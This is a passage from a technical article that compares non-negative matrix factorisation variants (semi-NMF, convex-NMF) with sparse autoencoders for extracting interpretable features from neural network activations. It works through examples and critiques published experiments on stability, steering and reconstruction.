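Clipping also damages the structure of the data that remain. In the table, it changes only one number, but two features can no longer reproduce the three rows exactly. In the third row, d₂ still lowers the activation of neuron 2 from 2 to 1, but clipping has removed its effect on that neuron from the second row.

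**Factorising similarities** avoids the sign problem by giving up on neurons. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, first compute a similarity for each pair of inputs. For activations of either sign they use

S_ij = exp(−‖a_i − a_j‖² / (2σ²))

where a_i is the row of activations for input i and σ is 0.4 times the median distance between inputs. These similarities always lie between 0 and 1. The method then finds a non-negative table W, with one row per input, such that S ≈ WWᵀ. To choose the number of columns, it hides some of the similarities and checks how well W predicts them.

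Mahner and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of human judgements, word associations, brain recordings and network activations. The network activations came from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, as it processed 1,854 photographs of objects. Some of the resulting dimensions corresponded to colour and to whether the object was animate. On every dataset, the dimensions from different random starts agreed well, with an average reliability above 0.82. None of the datasets contained activations from a language model processing text.

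This produces codes but no dictionary. W gives the strength of each dimension in each input but doesn't identify the neurons involved, so a researcher can't use it to reconstruct the activations or to steer the model, which would require adding a feature to its activations to change its output. The table of similarities also grows with the square of the number of inputs. For 100,000 tokens it has ten billion entries, or 40 GB at 4 bytes each, although the method can work from a sample of pairs.

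Distances don't preserve mixtures either. In the three-row example, the third input contains as much of d₂ as the second, but its 2 units of d₁ put it far from the second, so their similarity is only 0.04. Its similarity to the first input is 0.46, so the factorisation would group it mainly with the first.

**Splitting** gives each neuron two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part, much as Hoyer did with image patches. This keeps all the information, because subtracting the second column from the first recovers the original activation.

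Splitting doubles the number of columns and, more seriously, distorts the error measure. Suppose the dictionary contains the split versions of d₁ and d₂. Adding 2 times the first and 1 times the second gives neuron 2 a positive part of 2 and a negative part of 1. The difference is 1, which is correct, but the table gives this neuron a positive part of 1 and a negative part of 0, so NMF counts a squared error of 2. Combining two patterns that push a neuron in opposite directions therefore adds error, and NMF may need an extra feature for their combination.

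### Allowing negative features

We can fix this by subtracting the negative parts before measuring the error. The dictionary is then the difference between two non-negative tables, and since any table can be written that way, its entries can have any sign. This gives semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, define by the problem

minimise ‖A − ZD‖², with every entry of Z at least zero

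Semi-NMF requires only the codes to be non-negative, so both the activations A and the dictionary D can contain negative values. Ding and colleagues motivate it as a relaxation of k-means, where group averages can be negative and each code has a single 1 for its group. Semi-NMF instead lets a code contain any non-negative amounts of several features.

The fitting algorithm alternates between two updates. With the codes fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best dictionary in a single step:

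D ← (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

The matrix to invert is only k × k. With the dictionary fixed, every coefficient gets a multiplicative update:

z_ij ← z_ij · √( ((ADᵀ)⁺ + Z(DDᵀ)⁻)_ij / ((ADᵀ)⁻ + Z(DDᵀ)⁺)_ij )

Here M⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M, M⁻ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, and both set all other entries to zero. For example, if M = (3, −2), then M⁺ = (3, 0) and M⁻ = (0, 2). Sorting the terms by sign keeps both the numerator and the denominator non-negative.

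The next table shows one codes update on the three example rows, using the true dictionary and starting all coefficients at 1. DDᵀ has 2 on its diagonal, and its other entries are −1 because the two features push neuron 2 in opposite directions.

| Activations | Match with d₁ and d₂ (row of ADᵀ) | New code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | (4, −2) | (1.58, 0.50) | (2, 0) |
| (0, −1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0.58, 1.22) | (0, 1) |
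| (2, 1, 1) | (3, 0) | (1.41, 0.71) | (2, 1) |

For the first coefficient of the first row, the update factor is √((4 + 1)/(0 + 2)) = 1.58. The 4 is the match with the data. The 1 comes from the opposing feature, d₂, which lowers neuron 2, so the reconstruction needs more of d₁ to reach the same activation. The update reduces the total squared error from 10 to 2.29.

The square root comes from the proof that this update never raises the error. Lee and Seung's proof doesn't apply because it needs every entry of DDᵀ to be non-negative. Ding and colleagues use a different function that lies above the error and touches it at the current code c. If p_j and q_j are the numerator and denominator for coefficient j, the function is

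G(z) = Σ_j (q_j · z_j² / c_j − 2 · p_j · c_j · log z_j) + constant

Its slope is zero where q_j · z_j / c_j = p_j · c_j / z_j, so its minimum is at z_j = c_j · √(p_j/q_j). When all the data and features are non-negative, the factor √(p_j/q_j) is the square root of Lee and Seung's, so the update changes each coefficient in the same direction but by less. As with their update, a coefficient of exactly zero can never change. Ding and colleagues therefore start from the k-means groups and add 0.2 to every coefficient.

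A new input still gets its code from NNLS, which works just as well when features have negative entries.

### What remains of the parts

With semi-NMF, a coefficient still measures how much of a feature is present, and it can't be negative. But a feature can now subtract activity from neurons as well as add it. In the input (2, 1, 1), d₁ contributes 2 units to neuron 2, and d₂ removes one of them. We have to look at both features to understand the activation, which is the same difficulty that made PCA hard to interpret.

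The sign constraint on the codes turns out to be very weak. Gillis and Kumar, in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that the best semi-NMF with k features has an error no larger than the best factorisation with k − 1 features and no sign constraints at all. A simple trick shows why. Take any k − 1 features and add one more, equal to minus their sum:

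d_k = −(d₁ + … + d_(k−1))

Adding the same amount t to all k coefficients then leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, the mixture 3·d₁ − 1·d₂ becomes 4·d₁ + 0·d₂ + 1·d₃. We can remove every negative coefficient by choosing a large enough t for each input. With k = 100, the constraint therefore reduces accuracy by at most as much as dropping one of the 100 components from PCA, again computed without subtracting the mean.

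Ding and colleagues illustrate semi-NMF with seven data points of five measurements each, some positive and some negative. With two features, the residual is 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the SVD. They present semi-NMF as more interpretable than the SVD with no loss of accuracy, and its codes do separate the same two groups as k-means. However, all 14 coefficients are positive, so every point uses both features. The two features also have nearly opposite values on three of the five measurements, such as 0.70 and −0.72, so the reconstructions rely heavily on cancellation.

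The dictionary is also less uniquely determined than in NMF. The earlier test for ambiguity replaced d₁ with d₁ − t·d₂ and increased the coefficient of d₂ to compensate. In NMF, this gives another valid factorisation only if d₁ − t·d₂ has no negative entries, but in semi-NMF it does so for every positive t. A semi-NMF dictionary with two or more distinct features in use is therefore never unique without further constraints. Zeros in the data can make an NMF dictionary unique, but they don't have this effect in semi-NMF.

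A sparsity constraint on the codes or the dictionary can supply the missing restriction. With the replacement above, a larger t puts d₂ into the code of every input that uses d₁, which makes the codes less sparse. It also spreads the first feature over more neurons, which makes the dictionary less sparse.

Ding and colleagues offer a third option, convex-NMF, which requires every feature to be a weighted average of data points. On the same seven points, it produced four exact zeros among the 14 coefficients and features close to the k-means averages, but its residual was higher, at 0.309. For activations, each feature would be an average over real inputs, which a person can inspect.

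### Earlier work on language models

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned one dictionary for the hidden states of all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model. The dictionary typically has more features than the hidden states have dimensions. Its entries can be positive or negative but the codes must be non-negative, so the method is semi-NMF with an added sparsity requirement on the codes. The solver is FISTA.

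Later papers describe this method differently. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) calls it NMF and states that it found no concrete directions in activation space. However, each feature in the BERT dictionary is a vector in the space of hidden states, so it does define a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* more accurately describes the method as "Semi-NMF-like".

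Yun and colleagues followed features through the layers. At the input, one feature responded to every sense of the word "left". By layer 4, its strongest responses were all to "left" as a verb, as in "he has left". A classifier that used only this feature's coefficient at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. The comparison slightly favours the first classifier, which was trained on this one word and used a feature already known to track it.

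Other features appeared only in deeper layers. One responded to several adjectives in a row, and another to a measurement followed by its conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) extends CRAFT's approach to text. It applies NMF to the last layer of a text classifier and ranks the features by a sensitivity analysis of their effect on the prediction. The paper reports that, in sentiment analysis, these features matched human concepts better than those of other methods. Because the method uses ordinary NMF, it suits a classifier whose last layer has non-negative outputs. A layer with negative outputs would first need one of the changes above.

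### Semi-NMF on three language models

Shafran and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of semi-NMF on language models. Their paper has also appeared as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorised the MLP activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time, with k = 100, 200, 300 or 400.

Working on MLP neurons has a practical advantage. Since each neuron i writes a known vector v_i to the residual stream, a feature d_j writes

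f_j = d_j1·v₁ + d_j2·v₂ + … + d_jd·v_d

This gives a residual-stream direction that a researcher can add to the model's activations, and the entries of d_j show which neurons produce it.

To make the features sparse, Shafran and colleagues apply a mask at every training step. It keeps the 1% of each feature's entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers, it keeps 5%. A Llama-3.1-8B layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, so each feature uses about 143 of them. A hundred such features have about 14,300 non-zero entries, or one per neuron on average. Features can therefore cancel each other much less than in plain semi-NMF, though many features can still share some neurons.

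The least-squares step chooses all the entries together, so masking 99% of them to zero afterwards can raise the error. The surviving entries also no longer have the best values, for the same reason that clipping a least-squares code gives the wrong code. Refitting these entries after each mask would correct their values.

The paper describes the initialisation in two contradictory ways. According to the main text, the features start from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and the codes from a standard normal distribution. This would make about half of the code entries negative, and a multiplicative update can never change their sign. According to the appendix, the codes start from the uniform distribution and the features from the normal one, so the codes are non-negative, as required. Anyone repeating the experiment should follow the appendix.

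On Llama-3.1-8B, random, SVD and k-means initialisation scored about equally well. K-means initialisation needed 1,484 iterations on average, compared with 3,325 for random initialisation.

The data were 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. This is very little text for learning a dictionary of 100 to 400 features, so the experiments show what semi-NMF finds in a small, concentrated dataset. Shafran and colleagues leave dictionaries with thousands of features to future work.

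### Do the features respond to their concepts?

The detection test has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the text around the tokens with the largest coefficients for a feature and describes what they share.
2. It writes five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones.
3. The researchers compute the cosine similarity between the feature and the activations of each token, and keep the highest value in each sentence.
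4. The score is the logarithm of the average for the fitting sentences divided by the average for the neutral ones.

More than 75% of the features had a positive score in the layers and models tested, but a feature unrelated to its description would too about half the time. The average scores are better evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B with k = 100, they ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first. If the logarithms are natural, the fitting sentences typically had 1.6 times the similarity of the neutral ones in the last layer and 20 times in the first.

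Shafran and colleagues compared these features with those from two kinds of SAE. Semi-NMF generally did as well as or better than publicly available SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It also did better than SAEs that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features, though many of these SAEs had features that never activated. The researchers trained 252 SAEs to find good settings and still think more tuning could improve them.

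The test scores new sentences by their cosine similarity with each feature, not by their semi-NMF codes. Cosine similarity treats each feature separately, so two features that share neurons can both score highly when only one is present. For example, if the features are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) and the input is (3, 1, 0), NNLS gives the code (1, 0), but the input's cosine similarity with the second feature is 0.9. A test with NNLS codes would show whether the factorisation separates related concepts in new text.

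### Do the features change what the model writes?

For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model generated a continuation. They tried seven strengths, each set to change the model's next-token probabilities by a chosen KL divergence. Since a feature might suppress a concept, they also tried subtracting it. They sampled eight continuations for each combination of strength and sign, for a total of 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was.

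They ran this test on 100 features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Besides the two kinds of SAE, they included difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes a model's average activation over 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts its average over 72 neutral sentences. Difference-in-means is given the concept in advance, so it is a demanding comparison for a method that has to discover its features.

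Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Results for all methods depended on the layer. Steering in early layers could express the concept strongly but often damaged fluency, which lowered the combined score. The table gives semi-NMF's average combined score for Llama-3.1-8B at three mask settings.

| Entries kept per feature | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
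|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The 1% mask was best for steering in every layer. Shafran and colleagues claim it was also best for detection, but the 10% mask did better at detection in layers 6, 12 and 31. Features within a layer also differed widely. At layer 23, the standard deviation with the 1% mask was 0.32, so some features steered the model well and others hardly at all.

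The comparison with SAEs has two weaknesses. First, the public SAEs contain far more features, learned from much broader text, and the researchers drew 100 of these features at random. Semi-NMF's features came from sentences written to express clear concepts, which probably makes them easier to describe and steer with. Second, the SAEs trained on the 200 sentences remove that difference, but they had far less text than the millions of tokens SAEs normally learn from. Fitting semi-NMF to a large, general dataset would be a fairer test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which shares two authors with the semi-NMF paper, notes that large-scale comparisons remain limited.

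A language model also wrote the labels and judged the results. On 50 examples, its ratings agreed well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.8). For later layers, the labels come from the tokens that a feature most directly promotes or suppresses, and the test then measures whether amplifying the feature produces text about those tokens. This makes success easier for every method, so it needn't bias the ranking.

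### Shared neurons for the days of the week

Each semi-NMF feature is a combination of neurons, so researchers can check which neurons related features share. Shafran and colleagues had a language model write 200 sentences about units of time, and found a feature for each day of the week. These seven features shared many of their strongest neurons with each other, but few with randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features overlapped more with each other than with those for the other five days.

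They then amplified several groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". One group contained the neurons that all seven features share, and each of the others contained the neurons that belong to only one day's feature. They measured the change in each day's logit, which is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities.

| Day | Change from the shared neurons | Change from the day's own neurons | Range of changes to the other six days from the day's own neurons |
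|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | 5.7 | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | 5.4 | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | 5.8 | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday | 6.0 | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | 5.4 | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday | 4.7 | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's own neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which also raised Wednesday's logit, and Saturday's, which also raised Sunday's. Tuesday's neurons mainly lowered the other days' logits.

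The effect depends on which neurons the researchers amplify, which is good evidence that the neurons unique to each feature distinguish between days. The evidence that the shared neurons represent the idea of a weekday is weaker. The published results cover only the names of days, so they don't rule out an equal rise in every token's logit, which wouldn't change the probabilities. Measuring other tokens and amplifying the same number of random neurons would show whether the shared neurons represent this idea.

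### Merging features into broader ones

CRAFT splits a broad feature into narrower ones. Shafran and colleagues go in the other direction by applying semi-NMF to the dictionary itself. If A ≈ Z₀D₀ and D₀ ≈ Z₁D₁, then

A ≈ Z₀Z₁D₁

D₁ has fewer features than D₀, and Z₁ shows how the narrow features are built from the broad ones. The researchers repeated this with k = 400, 200, 100 and 50, then adjusted all the matrices together by gradient descent. In GPT-2 Small's activations on the sentences about time, features for individual days merged into features for parts of the week, which then merged into one for days in general.

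Such examples are easy to pick selectively, so they also ran a broader test on 873 sentences, with 500 features merging into 200. For each broad feature with at least two narrow ones, they measured what share of the ten tokens each narrow feature promoted most were also among the broad feature's top 50. The average was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly matched features.

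Shafran and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP's activations and not of the method. However, some overlap would arise from the factorisation alone. A broad feature has to help reconstruct its narrow features, so it tends to point between them and promote some of the same tokens. The average of two unrelated features would probably do the same. Using such averages as the baseline would show how much of the 46% and 37% comes from the model.

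## How does it compare with sparse autoencoders?

The language-model experiments in the previous section compared dictionaries of a few hundred features, learned from 200 sentences. Most SAEs are far larger, so those results can't show which method is better in general.

NMF and SAEs both model an input's activations as a sum of features with non-negative coefficients, but they differ in most other respects.

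| | NMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | no negative entries | either sign, usually with a constant added to every reconstruction |
| Sparsity of the codes | a by-product, unless the researcher adds a penalty | a penalty or a limit on active features |
| Usual size | fewer features than neurons | several times more features than neurons |
| Coding a new input | solve NNLS | one pass through an encoder |
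| Fitting | alternating updates of codes and dictionary | gradient descent |
| Main settings | number of features, error measure, starting point, stopping rule | dictionary size, sparsity target and several training settings |
| Rotating the axes | breaks non-negativity | makes no difference to the error |

The last row shows why NMF is more closely tied to neurons than an SAE is. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and NMF no longer applies because one entry is negative. Rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder along with the activations leaves its codes and error unchanged.

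NMF therefore makes most sense where single neurons are natural units, such as after a ReLU. The axes of a language model's residual stream are arbitrary, as *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out, so an SAE loses nothing by ignoring them. Semi-NMF doesn't depend on the axes either, unless the researcher adds a constraint such as the mask that limited each feature to 1% of the neurons.

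### What an encoder makes possible

The best argument for SAEs is scale. Explicit sparsity lets an SAE have more features than the layer has neurons without learning a trivial dictionary in which each feature is a single neuron. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at three points in every layer of two Qwen3 language models. Each SAE for the smaller model had 16,000 or 65,000 features. They used a sample of ten billion tokens of text, kept a tenth of it for testing, and trained on 14 GPUs.

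Solving for every code would take far longer than training an SAE at this size, although SAE training has been described as computationally intensive. For activations of dimension d and a dictionary of k features, one SAE training step takes about 10dk operations per input, from two matrix products in the forward pass and three in the backward pass. One projected gradient step of a non-negative least squares (NNLS) solver takes about 4dk when k is large, since it computes the reconstruction and then compares the mismatch with every feature. Fifty such steps take 200dk, 20 times as much as the SAE training step, and this doesn't include updating the dictionary.

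The comparison reverses for small dictionaries. With 512 neurons and 20 features, an SAE training step takes about 100,000 operations, while fifty passes of the NMF solver take about 60,000.

A trained SAE's encoder codes each new input in a single pass, but with an amortisation gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies fast inference as the main advantage of SAEs over classical dictionary learning.

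A larger dictionary isn't always better, though. On the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, He and colleagues found that the 65,000-feature SAEs preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-feature ones with the same target number of active features. They suggest the larger dictionary splits stable features into finer, less consistent pieces.

### What NMF offers in return

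NMF has fewer settings to tune than a sparse autoencoder. Besides the dictionary size, He and colleagues had to choose a learning rate, a batch size, two warm-up periods, three settings for the optimiser, a weight for the sparsity penalty, a target number of active features, and a bandwidth for training the activation thresholds. HALS has no learning rate, and its results depend heavily on the choice of k. This advantage shrinks if the researcher adds a sparsity penalty, and it mostly disappears if gradient descent replaces HALS.

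Solving for each code also makes the result easier to check. The KKT conditions show whether a code is the best one for the dictionary, and if it is, a missing feature can't be due to solver error. When a feature is missing from an SAE's code, either the activations lack the feature or the encoder failed to find it, and a researcher has to run a solver on the same dictionary to tell which.

Stability is the third advantage that researchers claim for NMF and its relatives, and it has the most direct evidence.

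### Stability against reconstruction

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models, each at five levels of sparsity. Three of the methods were SAEs: one with an L1 penalty, one that keeps a fixed number of features (TopK), and one that learns an activation threshold for each feature (JumpReLU). The other two were semi-NMF and convex-NMF.

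Plain NMF was not among them because the activations had negative values. According to the paper, the researchers standardised each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which creates negative entries even in a ReLU layer. They used ResNet50 elsewhere in the paper, and plain NMF would have worked on its final activations without standardisation.

They trained each method four times with different random seeds and measured stability as the average similarity of matched features. The table gives the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features and codes that are 90% zeros. R² is the share of the variation around the average activation that the reconstruction explains.

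| Method | R² | Stability | Stable rank of the dictionary | Highest similarity between two of its features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 128.0 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 | 0.999 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 | 0.973 |

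The two classical methods were much more stable than the three ordinary SAEs, but their reconstructions were worse. Semi-NMF left 33% of the variation unexplained, about three times as much as the TopK SAE. The other models showed the same trade-off.

However, the constraints of semi-NMF can't explain its poor reconstruction. An SAE has non-negative codes and an unrestricted dictionary, so every SAE solution is also a valid semi-NMF solution, apart from the constant that many SAEs add. With the same number of features and the same sparsity, the best semi-NMF solution must reconstruct the activations at least as well as the SAE's. Fel and colleagues fitted semi-NMF by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, which shrinks the coefficients, and the fit may also have stopped at a poor solution. The 67% reflects that fitting procedure more than semi-NMF itself. This argument doesn't cover plain and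 convex NMF, which do restrict the dictionary.

Fel and colleagues take a stability score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the features recur and half are new. The same average could also arise if every feature had a partial match with a similarity of 0.5, so distinguishing the two cases requires the individual similarity values.

The stable rank measures how evenly the features spread over directions. It is the sum of the features' squared lengths divided by the largest part of that sum lying along any one direction. Semi-NMF has a stable rank of 5.4, so the largest part is 1/5.4, or 19%, of the total, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues take a low stable rank as a sign of structure, such as broad concepts that several features share.

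But a low stable rank can also make high stability easy to achieve. A dictionary with 2,000 copies of the average activation would have a perfect stability score and be useless. Two sets of 2,000 random directions confined to the same five dimensions would match with an average similarity well over 0.9, because the space is so crowded. The semi-NMF dictionary is less degenerate than these examples, since its effective rank, which gives more weight to the smaller directions, is 186. But without a baseline of random dictionaries with the same spread, we don't know how much of the 0.925 stability score is real agreement.

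Measurements by Fel and colleagues ease the earlier worry that semi-NMF features cancel each other out. They measured how strongly features that are active together point in opposite directions, and found a value of 0.005 for semi-NMF and between 40 and 243 for the ordinary SAEs. The real difference is probably smaller than these numbers, because the measure also grows with the size of the coefficients and features that share a common direction automatically cancel less.

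They also tested whether each method could recover known objects. They made twelve sets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four objects, and gave every method as many features as the set had different objects (9 to 20). A method scored well if, for each object, some feature was above a threshold exactly when the object was present.

Semi-NMF scored between 83.0% and 84.2% on the four vision models, beating the best ordinary SAE on each by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Convex-NMF scored about 76%, and archetypal SAEs about 95% or higher. These scores are less impressive than they look, because if each object is equally common, always answering "absent" would score 56% with nine objects and 80% with twenty. Still, the test suggests that semi-NMF's poor reconstruction on ImageNet didn't come from a general inability to find features.

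### Did the runs start in the same place?

Archetypal SAEs seem to combine the strengths of both families. Each feature must be a weighted average of representative activations, for which Fel and colleagues used k-means centres, and the relaxed version allows small deviations from those averages. The reconstruction is almost as good as an ordinary SAE's, and the features are as stable as semi-NMF's.

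Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability comes from the experimental set-up, because every archetypal run started with the same k-means centres as its dictionary. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilisation shows that the data determine the features.

To test whether separate training runs learn similar features, researchers trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160m and tracked the average cosine distance from each feature to its closest match in the other run. For archetypal SAEs with random starting points, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

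A second experiment separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. Distance here is one minus the stability score, with features matched one to one, so a lower distance means greater stability.

| Method | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | R², DINOv2 | R², Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
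| Ordinary SAE, started from the k-means centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared starting point was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations better. This is convincing evidence that the archetypal constraint did not cause the stability, at least in these experiments. They covered one class of image (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings.

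Their other objection is that cosine similarity makes features look more alike than they are when the average activation is far from zero, because all features near that average point in roughly the same direction. For DINOv2, the average similarity between k-means centres was 0.298 before centring and almost zero afterwards. Standardising the activations would remove this problem. The archetypal SAE paper reports doing this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in its public code.

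Brzozowski and Chung did not test the stability of semi-NMF or convex-NMF. The argument about starting points applies to these methods only if the runs shared one. Shared starting points are common practice, since Ding and colleagues start semi-NMF from k-means groups, and NNDSVD gives the same start every time. The argument about cosine similarity applies most clearly to convex-NMF, whose features are averages of data points, but a baseline of 0.3 can't by itself account for scores of 0.93. The critique therefore does not overturn the classical result, though nobody has yet tried the test that the archetypal SAE failed on semi-NMF or convex-NMF.

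Ordinary SAEs are also more stable on some models than on others. With random starts, the TopK SAE had a stability of 0.57 on DINOv2 and 0.80 on Pythia-160m, so the gap in the vision experiments may be much narrower on language models. We also can't compare these scores with the earlier ones for plain NMF on ReLU layers, because even unrelated non-negative features can have a similarity of about 0.75.

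### Comparing dictionaries as cones

An SAE's dictionary, like an NMF dictionary, defines a cone of possible reconstructions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses these cones to compare dictionaries from different methods. A feature from one dictionary can be recovered from another exactly when it lies in the other's cone, which can be checked with non-negative least squares (NNLS).

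In the earlier example, the dictionary was (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The feature (1, 2, 1) lies in the dictionary's cone because it is the sum of the two vectors. The feature (1, 0, 0) lies outside the cone, and the closest point in the cone is (½, ½, 0), which has half the feature's squared length. Rocchi and colleagues call this fraction of squared length **coverage**, and compute it with a small L1 penalty so that each recovery uses few dictionary features.

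Rocchi and colleagues describe both NMF and SAEs as projecting activations onto a cone, but this description leaves out some differences. An SAE's encoder may map an activation to a point that isn't the closest one in the cone. The constant in an SAE's reconstruction moves the tip of the cone away from the origin. A limit on the number of active features also excludes most of the cone's interior.

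Their experiments don't include NMF. They compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use those predictions to classify the image. Besides coverage, they measure

- how closely each SAE feature's direction correlates with a labelled concept's direction;
- how closely their activations correlate across images;
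- how well a linear model predicts the concept scores from the SAE's codes (R²);
- whether the most active features and the most active concepts match on each image (F1).

A sanity check compared a trained TopK SAE with one that had random weights. These are the averages for DINOv2 on ImageNet.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Average of the two correlations | 0.35 | 0.16 |
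| R² | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The random SAE scored much better on coverage but worse on every other measure. Random features point in all directions, so with enough of them the cone fills the whole space. In a plane, the three features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) already reach every point. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage is not sufficient on its own. Coverage would be particularly misleading in a comparison with plain NMF, whose cone always stays in the positive orthant.

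The trained SAE's 1% coverage is also hard to reconcile with their hypothesis that a good dictionary's cone should contain the labelled concepts. One likely reason for the low coverage is that a concept bottleneck model learns directions for detecting concepts, while a dictionary contains the patterns that concepts produce. These differ whenever features overlap. For example, if the features are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the direction (⅔, ⅓, −⅓) detects the first and ignores the second. Its negative entry puts it outside the cone, so even the correct dictionary covers only 75% of it.

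They also varied the size of the dictionary and found the best compromise at about twice as many features as dimensions. Larger dictionaries gave little extra coverage, and the correlations and F1 declined. If the same holds for other methods, NMF's size limit excludes some useful features, but a dictionary may not need to be 30 times as large as the layer.

### Is NMF unsuitable for neural activations?

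*Understanding AI from the Inside* states that classical NMF isn't suitable for neural network activations because they can be negative. Activations can be negative in the residual stream and in GELU and gated layers, which covers most current language models, but not in ReLU layers. The experiments on ResNet50, VGG-19 and AlphaZero used plain NMF without changing the activations. The survey's summary table qualifies its claim by recommending NMF for "naturally non-negative domains".

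Two further objections in the survey are that NMF doesn't explicitly encourage sparsity and that large dictionaries require a lot of computation. An L1 penalty or a hard limit addresses the first objection but adds another setting. The second is valid for solving every code exactly. But Fel and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to activations from 1.28 million images, which for DINOv2 means over 250 million rows, so size alone doesn't rule these methods out.

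Systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. The vision study is large, but it covers no language models and omits plain NMF, and its semi-NMF fits fall well short of what the method can achieve in principle.

### Single neurons as the baseline

Both methods assume that a dictionary is easier to understand than the neurons themselves. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that about nine in ten "neuron poles" (apparently either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have a single main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% seem to have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

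Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts with one neuron. He now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These responses are better evidence than a label that fits only the original images, because the new description also covers what the neuron should ignore.

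Other examples are looser. One language-model neuron responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one concept that branched out. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to explain neurons, supports his concern. It found that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and that forcing one description on each neuron produces vague generalisations.

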